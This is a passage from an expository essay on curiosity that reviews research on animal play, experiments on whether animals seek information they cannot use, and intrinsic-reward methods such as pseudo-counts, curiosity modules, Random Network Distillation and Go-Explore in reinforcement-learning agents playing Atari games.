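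These estimates depend on knowing which species *don't* play, and for most species nobody knows. In *Learning from play in octopus* (2014), Kuba, Gutnick and Burghardt knew of only four papers on exploration and play in octopuses, covering two species. Most cephalopods live in the open waters of the deep sea, where nobody can watch them systematically. Even a closely watched animal can seem never to play. Jarmoluk and Pelled kept their octopuses for 93 days on average, with cameras running day and night, and saw one of the three that played do so only once. That octopus had the cap for only part of that time, but a week-long study could easily have missed the behaviour.

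Two or three independent origins of play would be stronger evidence for the prediction about other planets than a long list of playful mammals. They would suggest that play evolves repeatedly, but whether they also suggest this about curiosity depends on why these animals play.

### Practice, surprises, surplus or accident

Karl Groos argued in 1898 that young animals play to perfect the instincts they will need as adults. If so, play should resemble adult skills and be most common in the young, and animals that play more should later perform better. Play often fits the first two predictions, but some of the best-known tests did not support the third. Tim Caro found in 1980 that kittens that had grown up with toys were no better at catching prey, and Lynda Sharpe found in 2005 that wild meerkats that had play-fought more were no more likely to win fights as adults. However, a 2015 study of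 wild Assamese macaques found that those that played more acquired motor skills earlier, though they grew more slowly.

The timing of play indirectly supports the idea that play is practice. John Byers and Curt Walker proposed in 1995 that play in young rodents and cats peaks when experience can most readily change the brain, particularly the cerebellum. Galpayage Dona and colleagues note a parallel in bumblebees, whose centres for learning and memory change most in the first seven days of adult life. They acknowledge that this shared timing does not establish that play causes the brain changes or the reverse. Practice for adulthood also cannot explain why adults play, as they do in several of the social mammals that Palagi (2023) discusses in *Adult play and the evolution of tolerant and cooperative societies*.

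Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play trains mammals for the unexpected. An animal that tumbles, spins or lets a weaker partner get on top of it learns to recover from losing its balance or advantage, and not to panic. This hypothesis predicts that animals will deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage when they play, and that the benefits will appear more in accidents and emergencies than in routine hunting or fighting. A test that only counts captured prey could miss those benefits. The flies fit part of this hypothesis, since they give up control of their movement to a spinning disc. Triphan and colleagues suggest that being moved by an outside force helps an animal refine its internal model of its own body, but they have not yet tested this.

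Burghardt's surplus resource theory holds that play-like behaviour can first appear when animals have spare food and energy, protection, a long youth and a brain complex enough to get bored. The behaviour may be useless at first, but if it happens to bring an advantage, selection can elaborate it. The theory predicts simple play without benefits in many lineages and complex play with benefits in a few. Pellis and Pellis find roughly this pattern in mouse-like rodents. There is little evidence that the simplest play fighting has benefits, but more complex forms appear to improve sexual performance, and the most complex also improve wider social and cognitive skills.

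Keepers fed and protected the dragon, the turtle, the octopuses and the bees, as the theory would predict. This is weak support, because captive animals are also the easiest to watch. Kuba and colleagues' finding that hunger made no difference to octopus play fits the theory less well, although a day without food may be too short to have an effect.

Play might also remain a by-product that never becomes useful. The usual objection is that selection should have removed useless play, because play uses energy and risks injury. *To play or not to play?* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) weakened that objection with a simulation. The simulated animals could rest or forage, and mutants could also play, which used energy, carried a higher risk of death than resting and had no benefit. This useless play still spread through the whole population and persisted at a low rate. The model suggests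 that players can harm themselves but harm others more. When play improved foraging instead, it spread quickly and animals spent more and more time on it, until the population of players collapsed and play disappeared. Real animals need not behave like these, but the fact that play uses energy and risks injury is evidently not enough to establish that it is useful.

To test for a benefit directly, researchers would have to prevent some animals from playing. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* describes this as difficult in practice and ethically troubling. Isolating a young rat, for instance, deprives it of company and exercise as well as play. The evidence on children is also inconclusive. The psychologist Laura Schulz told Knowable Magazine that children who play pretend more do not turn out smarter or do better.

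### Play and brain size

If play trains the brain, or requires a complex one, animals with larger brains for their size should play more. In 2001, Andrew Iwaniuk, John Nelson and Sergio Pellis found this pattern across orders of mammals, but not among related species within the orders they examined. The broad correlation may therefore reflect something else that differs between orders, such as how long the young depend on their parents. Kerrie Lewis and Robert Barton linked social play in primates to the size of the cerebellum, which suggests that total brain size may be the wrong measure.

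Gisela Kaplan found in 2020 that brain mass in birds was related to play but not to tool use, which is surprising if tool use is seen as the mark of intelligence. The finding does not show whether playing favours larger brains, larger brains make play possible, or a long and protected youth allows both. If bumblebees play, then play does not require a large brain, though one may help an animal play in complex ways.

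### Whether animals play in order to learn

Play can yield information. An octopus that releases a cap into the current can learn how the cap drifts. Flies can learn from handling objects too. Huetteroth (2025), in *Object learning*, discusses an experiment in which flies came to prefer immobile balls after touching them. Groos listed curiosity as one of his nine kinds of play.

It is much less clear that animals play because they want to find something out. Most of the octopuses' play came after they had explored the Lego, when they presumably had less to learn about it. The bees got no faster at rolling balls with experience, so they showed no obvious sign of learning a skill. If they rolled the balls to learn about them, older bees that lacked that knowledge should have been interested too, but they rolled far fewer. Young bees may be more curious because they have longer to use what they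 learn. The simpler explanation is that bees find rolling rewarding at a certain age, whether or not they learn from it.

Animals could inherit a liking for rolling, wrestling or spinning that has nothing to do with learning, just as Singh and colleagues' learner would have kept opening boxes long after it had nothing left to learn about them. Such a liking would support part of the drive reading, because it would show that evolution gives animals motives that don't depend on an expected external reward. But curiosity also requires the animal to be seeking information.

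To test whether bees play to learn or only because they enjoy the movement, one could give them two kinds of ball that are equally easy to roll. One kind would roll straight, and the other would have an off-centre weight, so that a bee could gradually learn to predict its path. Bees that enjoy only the movement should have no lasting preference, while those that play to learn should favour the weighted balls until they have mastered them and then lose interest.

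## Testing whether animals want information they cannot use

A bee that rolls a ball or a monkey that handles a strange toy may enjoy the activity whether or not it learns anything. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used a more controlled test, in which an animal can find out early whether food is coming but cannot use the information in that situation to get more of anything else it wants. Such information is called non-instrumental. If an animal keeps choosing it, and even gives up food for it, the animal seems to want the information itself. But there are several other possible explanations, and researchers still disagree about which is right.

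### One trial and what it costs

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, ran a clear version of the test with starlings. A bird starts a trial by pecking a flashing key, and a white key then lights up on each side. If the bird pecks the informative key, that key turns one colour when food is coming and another when it is not. If it pecks the other key, that key also turns one of two colours, but food is equally likely after both, so the bird has to wait to find out. With either key, the bird gets two pellets or nothing after ten seconds, and it can't change the outcome while it waits.

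The informative key gave food on 20% of trials and the other key on 50%. Over 100 choices, a bird that always chose the informative key would get 20 meals instead of 50. On the standard measure, the information has no value to offset that loss, because it cannot change what the bird does. Yet six starlings chose the informative key 99.9% of the time. They still preferred it overwhelmingly when it gave food on only 10% of trials, which meant giving up 80% of the food they could have got from the other key. At 5%, they chose it about 75% of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this did not differ reliably from chance. When it never gave food, they switched to the other key.

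The starlings understood what the colours meant. When they chose between the colours directly, they usually preferred the one that guaranteed food to those that meant a 50% chance of food, and they nearly always preferred those to the one that meant no food.

### From a pedal to a price in juice

*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes the forerunner of this task, which L. Benjamin Wyckoff invented. A pigeon pecked a white key that delivered food every 30 seconds during some periods and never during others. If the pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in periods with food and green in periods without it. The pedal had no effect on the food, but pigeons readily learned to press it. Psychologists call such actions observing responses. Wyckoff's pigeons could have used the information to save effort by resting while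 the key was green, so later versions removed this advantage by delivering food without further pecking.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, ran the test on two macaques. A monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one, and a few seconds later it received a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability. If it chose one colour, it saw a cross before a large drink and a wavy pattern before a small one. If it chose the other, the same shapes appeared at random. Within days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey did so almost always.

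Monkeys will also give up rewards for such information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn early how a gamble had turned out. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, used closely matched tasks to measure how much monkeys and people would give up. They varied each offer's expected reward and calculated how much more an uninformative offer had to provide before the subject chose it as often as an informative one. For 565 people playing for coins, the difference was about one cent, or 17% of the average expected reward. One monkey gave up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16%.

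*Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports an experiment by Jennifer Bussell and colleagues in which thirsty mice poked their noses into one of two ports. Both ports gave water equally often, but only one released odours that revealed whether water was coming. The mice preferred that port, and still did when it gave slightly less water.

Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, ran the first such test on a fish. Eight goldfish chose between two sides of a tank by swimming to one. Both sides gave food half the time after a five-second wait, but on one side coloured circles showed whether food was coming. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish on average developed no preference for either side.

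| Animals | Choices of the informative option | Sacrifice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (565) | 69% | About 17% of the average expected reward | Bromberg-Martin and colleagues |
| Macaques (2) | About 80% and nearly 100% | None in this task | Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka |
| Rats (8) | 99.8% | None in this task | Ajuwon and colleagues |
| Mice | 78% | None at first, then 4 to 6 microlitres of water | Thau |
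| Pigeons | Strong preference | Up to 80% of the food | *To know or not to know?* |
| Starlings (6) | 99.9% | 60% of the food, and later 80% | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Goldfish (8) | No preference | None | Ajuwon and colleagues |

These percentages can't be used to rank the species by curiosity, because the waits, the rewards and what the animals had to give up differed. Rats, for example, gave up at least 20% of their food for information in some experiments, but in several others they showed no preference for an informative option that yielded less reward. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) also lists crows among the species that will give something up for information.

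### Whether animals want bad news

*Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) finds evidence for two explanations from the 1950s. Berlyne proposed that information is rewarding because it reduces uncertainty. Wyckoff proposed that animals are attracted to good news. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes attractive, much as a clicker does for a dog in training. A signal that no food is coming may repel the animal, but less strongly than the food signal attracts it. An animal could then prefer the informative option without caring about uncertainty.

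A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a signal's attraction equals the square of the chance of food it announces, a formula that Wyckoff and, later, economists suggested. If both options pay half the time, the informative one is worth

$$0.5\times1^2+0.5\times0^2=0.5,$$

while the uninformative one, whose signals always mean a 50% chance, is worth only $0.5^2=0.25$. But squaring is not enough to explain the starlings. With a 20% chance of food, their informative key would be worth 0.2, less than the other key's 0.25. To explain why they still preferred it at 10%, a signal of a 50% chance would have to be less than a tenth as attractive as a signal of certain food.

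The two explanations differ most clearly over bad news, which reduces uncertainty as much as good news does. Ajuwon and colleagues tested this with three groups of eight rats, using two levers that each produced food half the time. For one group, the informative lever produced one sound when food was coming and another when it was not. A second group heard a sound only when food was coming, and a third only when it was not. If rats cared only about a distinct signal of good news, the third group should not have preferred the informative lever.

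By the end, the rats that heard only bad news were choosing the informative option 90% of the time, compared with 99.8% for rats that heard both sounds and 98.8% for those that heard only good news. However, the rats that heard only bad news took longer to develop the preference. If reducing uncertainty were all that mattered, they should have developed it as quickly as the others. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that neither explanation, in its original form, accounts for the results, though both mechanisms could operate together.

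Starlings behaved similarly. When no signal announced food, they at first strongly preferred the key that gave more food, but within 14 sessions they were choosing the informative key about 98% of the time. Pigeons are the main exception. In several older experiments, they did not keep making observing responses when the only signal they could get was bad news.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because no experiment can offer only bad news. If hearing a sound lowers the chance of food, not hearing it must raise that chance. For the rats in the third group, silence after pressing the informative lever meant that food was certain. They evidently learned this, because they spent more than twice as long with their heads in the feeder during silence as during the sound. Silence could therefore have become attractive in the way Wyckoff proposed. The experiment shows that rats will press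 the informative lever without a conspicuous signal of good news, but it does not show that they want to hear bad news.

A better test would use news that is neither good nor bad, such as which of two equally liked foods is coming. *To know or not to know?* recommends testing whether animals seek information about the type or quality of a reward, and about matters unrelated to food. It presents rhesus macaques as the most convincing case of human-like curiosity in another animal, because they prefer information more strongly when uncertainty is greater and seek information about what they would have received had they chosen differently. But a desire for information may not be general. Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found in *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information* that attitudes to information about rewards are separable from attitudes to information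 about punishments.

The evidence that people seek bad news is stronger. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe a game in which players inflated a virtual balloon for money and could then ask how much more they might have won. They usually learned that they had stopped too soon. The information was useless to them and made them feel worse, but they still waited, made physical efforts and even paid to get it. An attraction to good news does not easily explain this.

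People also pay for information that resolves no uncertainty. In Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' task, they paid an average of 1.06 cents for information when the reward was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was already certain, so only the difference, about a third of a cent, can be attributed to uncertainty. The researchers suggest that some people wanted an extra picture, or confirmation that their money was coming.

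### Savouring and preparing

Animals might choose early news because they enjoy looking forward to food. A starling that sees the colour for food has ten seconds of pleasant anticipation, and the information is worth having if this pleasure outweighs the disappointment of bad news. This explanation predicts that longer waits will make information more attractive. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that they do in mice. But a longer wait also means more time in uncertainty, so the result fits Berlyne's explanation equally well. It is harder to explain through pleasant anticipation why people pay for information that brings regret.

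Animals might also prefer information because it helps them prepare, for example by salivating or moving to the feeder. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested this by adding a later signal that always revealed the drink's size about a second and a half before it arrived. The monkeys could now prepare whichever target they chose, but they still preferred to know earlier. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the target colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative colour.

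Preparation is a greater concern with the mice, because at the informative port they waited for the odour before licking the spout, while at the other port they started licking at once. The information may therefore have spared them some useless licking. Saving effort in this way is unlikely to make up for the 80% of their food that starlings and pigeons give up.

### A foraging rule in the wrong place

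Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings were following a rule that works in the wild. A predator that sees its prey vanish down a hole stops chasing and looks for something else. In the laboratory, a bird that sees the colour that signals no food still has to wait ten seconds, but it may value the option as if it could leave.

Let $p$ be the chance of a catch, $t$ the length of a chase and $s$ the time it takes to find each prey, and ignore the time spent eating. A predator that always finishes the chase makes $p/(s+t)$ catches per unit of time. One that knows at once when a chase is hopeless, and abandons it, makes $p/(s+pt)$. If the animal leaves search time out of its valuation, these rates become $p/t$ and $1/t$. With a ten-second wait, the informative key then seems to yield six meals a minute however rarely it delivers food, while the other key seems to yield three. This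 would explain why cutting the informative key's chance of food from 20% to 10% made almost no difference to the birds.

The argument depends heavily on leaving out search time. In the experiment, 25 seconds passed between trials. If finding prey took that long, a bird that could abandon hopeless chases would get about 0.44 meals a minute from the 20% option and 0.86 from the 50% option. The 20% option would be better only if finding the next prey took less than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues recognise that their explanation requires the birds to ignore search time, and argue that this follows from how animals learn the relative value of options that share the same background. But birds that ignore search time would also choose wrongly in many natural settings, even if they could use the information.

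When the researchers delayed the informative colours until the end of the ten seconds, starlings almost never chose them. The foraging explanation predicts this, but so does any explanation in which the animal wants to know early. The rats are a problem for the original version of the foraging explanation, because they lose their preference when they must give up a lot to get the information. Later versions are meant to account for such differences between species.

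Even if the foraging explanation is right about why the preference evolved, the starlings might still be curious, because an animal can have a motive without wanting the benefit that made it evolve. But if starlings ignore waits they know will end without food when they compare options, they may not want information. Experimenters could help separate these possibilities by offering news about which of two equally liked foods is coming, since every wait would then end with food.

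### What neurons can show

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain usually fire in a burst when an animal's prospects turn out better than expected, and fall briefly silent when they turn out worse. Their activity resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning. While the two macaques did the original task, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 neurons that appeared to release dopamine and that responded to the value of water. As a group, these neurons were more active when the monkey saw the target that led to information than when it saw the other target. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when that monkey chose information more often.

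This shows that some neurons respond to the prospect of both water and information, but not why the monkey values information. If the cross had become attractive because it came before large drinks, the target leading to it would be attractive too, and the neurons would respond the same way. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this explanation from others. *The value of what's to come* reports midbrain activity in people that fits a model based on savouring, so similar signals can support different theories.

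Bromberg-Martin and colleagues later tested whether the lateral habenula, a small structure that influences dopamine neurons, has a causal role in monkeys' choices. When they applied a weak electrical current to it, the monkeys chose as if the offer they were considering had lost value. The lateral habenula therefore helps determine choices, but this result still does not show where the value of information comes from.

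Other parts of the brain represent information separately from food or water. Blanchard and colleagues found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, represented the value of information and of water independently. In mice, about 20% of neurons in that region changed their activity when information was available, and the pattern differed from the one for the amount of water. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe a circuit in monkeys that becomes active when a reward is uncertain, with activity rising until the moment the monkey expects to find out. Inactivating parts of this circuit made monkeys worse at shifting their gaze towards informative signals. These findings are better evidence for a distinct motive to get information than the dopamine results, though the information was still about rewards.

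Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also suggest why such a motive might be useful. When a signal soon after an action reveals what is coming, the brain can credit that action at once instead of waiting for the drink. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms also benefit from early signals, but they assign no value to getting them. One popular algorithm tends to avoid them.

### What the goldfish mean for universality

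The goldfish had learned what the signals meant, since they stayed close to the feeder when food was certain or possible and swam away when it was not coming. Ajuwon and colleagues argue that if ordinary learning about good news were enough to produce a preference for information, goldfish should have that preference too. They therefore suggest that animals that prefer information may have evolved a special mechanism for seeking it.

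Another of their results weakens this argument. When the goldfish could choose between the signals directly, they avoided the one for no food but were indifferent between the ones for certain food and a 50% chance of food. Wyckoff's explanation works only if the signal for certain food is much more attractive than the signal for a 50% chance. It predicts that an animal that likes both equally and dislikes the signal for no food will avoid the informative side. The goldfish were indeed slower to approach the informative side when only one side was available. Goldfish may therefore lack the preference because they value these signals differently from birds and mammals, whether or not birds and mammals have a special mechanism.

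The wait may also have been too short. Monkeys developed a preference for information with a wait of that length, but the starlings and rats waited ten seconds, and longer waits strengthen the preference. The study also tested only eight laboratory-bred goldfish, which cannot represent tens of thousands of fish species.

If the result holds up, it would refute the claim that every animal able to learn from rewards wants early news of them. It would count against the drive reading only if goldfish found no other information rewarding. Zebrafish kept returning to certain new objects, which suggests that fish may care about other kinds of information. The result is consistent with the pay-off reading, because the news was useless to the goldfish and they gave up nothing to get it.

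The positive results also do not show that the preference is universal. All of the species that prefer information are mammals or birds, and they could have inherited the preference from a common ancestor or evolved it only a few times. As of October 2024, *To know or not to know?* found no data from any invertebrate. It proposes testing the common cuttlefish, which is only distantly related to vertebrates. If cuttlefish gave up food for information they could not use, while goldfish and other fish did not, it would be much more likely that the preference had evolved separately in cuttlefish.

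## Building curiosity into a learning agent as a reward

Experimenters have to infer what a starling or a goldfish wants from what it chooses, but the designer of a learning agent writes the agent's reward. Since 1990, researchers have turned several ideas of curiosity into formulas for an intrinsic reward and watched what agents do with them. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the agent learns from a weighted sum. If $r_t$ is the task reward at time $t$, $i_t$ the intrinsic reward and $w$ a weight, the agent learns to maximise

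$$\hat r_t=r_t+w\,i_t.$$

Designers often call $i_t$ an exploration bonus and add it mainly because task rewards can be very rare. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a coffee machine. A robot that moves at random may never get there, so it has nothing to learn from. Rewarding it for getting closer can lead it into a dead end.

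The standard test of such bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the game to illustrate why random exploration fails when rewards are sparse. The player scores for actions such as picking up a key or opening a door, and hundreds of correct moves can separate one reward from the next.

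### A picture, a pattern and noise

Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens. The first shows a still picture that the agent already predicts perfectly, the second shows a pattern it can learn, and the third shows random noise. The table gives the agent's prediction error, learning progress and count bonus on four visits to each screen. A designer might use any of the three as a reward. Learning progress is the fall in prediction error from one visit to the next. The count bonus is $1/\sqrt n$ the $n$th time the agent sees something, where the picture and the pattern each count as one thing and every noisy image counts as new.

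| | Picture | Pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Learning progress | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Count bonus | 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the pattern at first. After one visit, the pattern and the noise offer equal rewards. After two, the noise offers twice as much, so the agent switches to the noise and stays there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for learning progress prefers the pattern as long as it is still learning. Its reward halves with each visit, and the total can never exceed 1, its initial error. Once it has learned the pattern, it has no reason to watch any of the screens. The count bonus fails in the same way as prediction error, because the noise keeps giving a reward of 1 while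 the other screens give less with every visit.

### Counting visits

Counting is well justified in worlds with few enough states to list. An agent's uncertainty about what an action does shrinks roughly in proportion to $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$. A bonus of $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$ is therefore large where the agent knows little, and after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after one. Theorists have proved limits on how far an agent with this kind of bonus can fall short of the best possible behaviour in these worlds.

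In a video game almost every screen differs from every earlier one by at least a few pixels, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given those the agent has seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ its probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat N$ is the count for that screen and $\hat n$ the total. Solving for $\hat N$ gives

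$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns it from 1% to 2%, the model had a lot to learn from it, and the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10. The agent then receives a bonus proportional to $(\hat N+0.01)^{-1/2}$.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and rose with further crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory behind the method requires its density model to learn more slowly over time. A model that kept adjusting as strongly to each new screen would make familiar things look new.

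Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus, an agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames of play, and one run reached 6,600 points. The researchers also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tried it on 60 games. The algorithm failed to do at least 50% better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

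Pseudo-counts reduce the problem with noise only if the density model treats different noisy images as similar, which depends on the model's design.

### Rewarding surprise

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the idea of rewarding an agent for its prediction errors to 1990. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward increases with the model's error. As the model improves, familiar places stop producing reward and the agent moves on.

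Applied to raw images, this has a problem that Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* with leaves moving in a breeze. No agent can predict where each leaf will be, so the error never falls and the agent keeps watching. They wanted the agent to be curious only about things that it can affect or that can affect it, and they built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to achieve this. The module works as follows:

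1. A network turns the images before and after an action into two short lists of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training on this task pushes the network to keep details that help identify the action. It has no reason to keep the leaves.
3. A forward model predicts $\phi(s_{t+1})$ from $\phi(s_t)$ and the action. Call its prediction $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
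4. The agent receives the squared error as its reward, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

$$i_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

An agent whose only reward was curiosity crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros., and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then tried surprise as the only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can use it to learn to stay alive, which is enough to score well in some games. They compared several ways of describing the images. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games using features from an inverse model, and in 70% using features from a network with fixed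 random weights.

Curious agents sometimes learned complex behaviour. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. As the agent removed bricks, the remaining pattern became more complicated, so scoring points also led to surprises. The agent avoided dying because death returned it to the familiar full wall. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel.

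Beating random play is a weak test, though, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in many games because designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, success at Mario is limited evidence that curiosity would work in a forest or an office, where nobody has arranged for novelty to lead to success.

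### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also tested a noisy TV, using a maze of nine rooms in which the agent earned a reward only at a goal in the farthest room. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

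An inverse model can filter out leaves, which move whatever the agent does, but not this television, because the agent's own action changes the picture. The agent can therefore keep producing surprise without learning anything.

Even an agent with a perfect model of the world will often mispredict truly random outcomes, so if it is rewarded for prediction errors, it will look for the most random outcomes it can find. In a world that isn't random, an agent whose model is too simple, or that cannot see something important, will also keep making errors that it can't distinguish from randomness. Sorg and colleagues' bird had this problem in the dark squares, and the best reward for it included a penalty for surprise.

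### From near zero to superhuman at Montezuma's Revenge

A few months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. They took a network $f$ with random weights that never change, and trained a second network $\hat f$ to give the same output for every image the agent saw. The reward is the remaining difference:

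$$i_t=\lVert\hat f(x_t)-f(x_t)\rVert^2.$$

Each image $x_t$ has exactly one correct answer, so chance plays no part in the error, and the randomness of what comes next is no longer a source of reward. The second network can also learn the first network's answers, so its error should be large mainly for images unlike those it has trained on. In effect the reward measures novelty, much as a pseudo-count does. But a screen of noise that looked new at every moment could still attract the agent if the second network did not learn to generalise from one noisy image to another.

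The noisy-TV problem also arose in experiments that were not designed to produce it. Researchers often make a game repeat the player's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next image learned to stand near the boundary between two rooms. It could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so it went back and forth and kept earning the bonus. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than an agent with no bonus. The agent had a drive for surprise but was gaining no knowledge, so cases like this distinguish the drive reading of curiosity from the knowledge reading.

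| Player of Montezuma's Revenge | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents before 2016 | Close to 0 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Agent with pseudo-counts | 3,700 | Burda and colleagues |
| Agent without a bonus, 2018 | 2,497 | Burda and colleagues |
| Agent with a bonus for errors about the next image | 400 | Burda and colleagues |
| Random Network Distillation | 8,152 | Burda and colleagues |
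| Average human | 4,753 | Burda and colleagues |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore with information about the game | 1,731,645 | Ecoffet and colleagues |

These scores are not directly comparable because the agents trained for very different lengths of time. Bellemare and colleagues' best run reached 6,600 points within 100 million frames, while most runs with Random Network Distillation used nearly 2 billion. Even so, Random Network Distillation was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level and scored 17,500 points. Agents that received no game score still found more than half of the rooms.

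The method helped much less in other games. In Pitfall!, agents found no positive reward with or without the bonus. In Private Eye, they averaged 8,666 points with the bonus and 105 without it, but the average human scores 69,571. In Solaris, the bonus made little difference.

The agents also had trouble planning far ahead in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. To reach it, a player must save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening them earns points immediately. The bonus gave agents too little reason to save their keys, and they rarely did so. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles local exploration, such as learning what happens when the agent touches an object, but not long-term plans.

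### Remembering where to go back to

Go-Explore, developed by Ecoffet and colleagues, reached its much higher scores without rewarding the agent for novelty. They argue that earlier methods failed because of detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent uses up the bonus near a promising place, goes elsewhere, and then forgets how to return. In derailment, the random actions that help an agent explore also stop it from getting back to where exploration should begin, since one wrong step near a trap ends the attempt.

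Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and the moves that led to each one. It groups similar screens into one cell by shrinking the images, so that the archive stays a manageable size. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It returns to that cell, usually by restoring the game to the saved state.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
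4. It adds any new cells, and replaces old routes when it finds better ones.

Afterwards, an agent uses the best routes as demonstrations to learn to play the game when its moves do not always work as intended.

With cells based on the room number, the player's position, the level and the keys, the trained agents beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. Go-Explore also scored higher than the average human in Pitfall! and quickly found ways to succeed in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. In the same task, an agent with a count-based bonus and the same description of the world found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

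Go-Explore still seeks novelty, because its archive grows only when it finds new cells. But the search follows a rule that its designers wrote, and the agent that finally plays the game does not need a preference for novelty. This supports Soares's view that a system can gain the benefits of curiosity without the drive. Go-Explore can restore its world to an earlier state, which no animal can do. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent learns to return to a cell through its own actions, so the idea doesn't depend entirely on restoring earlier states.

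### Paying for changes of mind

Surprise and learning come apart whenever an outcome is unpredictable but uninformative. Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent has a probability $w(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ and an observation changes it to $w'(h)$, the gain in bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_h w'(h)\log_2\frac{w'(h)}{w(h)}.$$

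Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it lands tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has gained 1 bit. If it lands heads, the chance that the coin has two heads rises to two thirds, a gain of only about 0.08 bits. The expected gain from the toss is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, every later toss is as unpredictable as a toss can be, but the agent learns nothing from it. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore lose interest in a noisy TV after learning that its output is noise.

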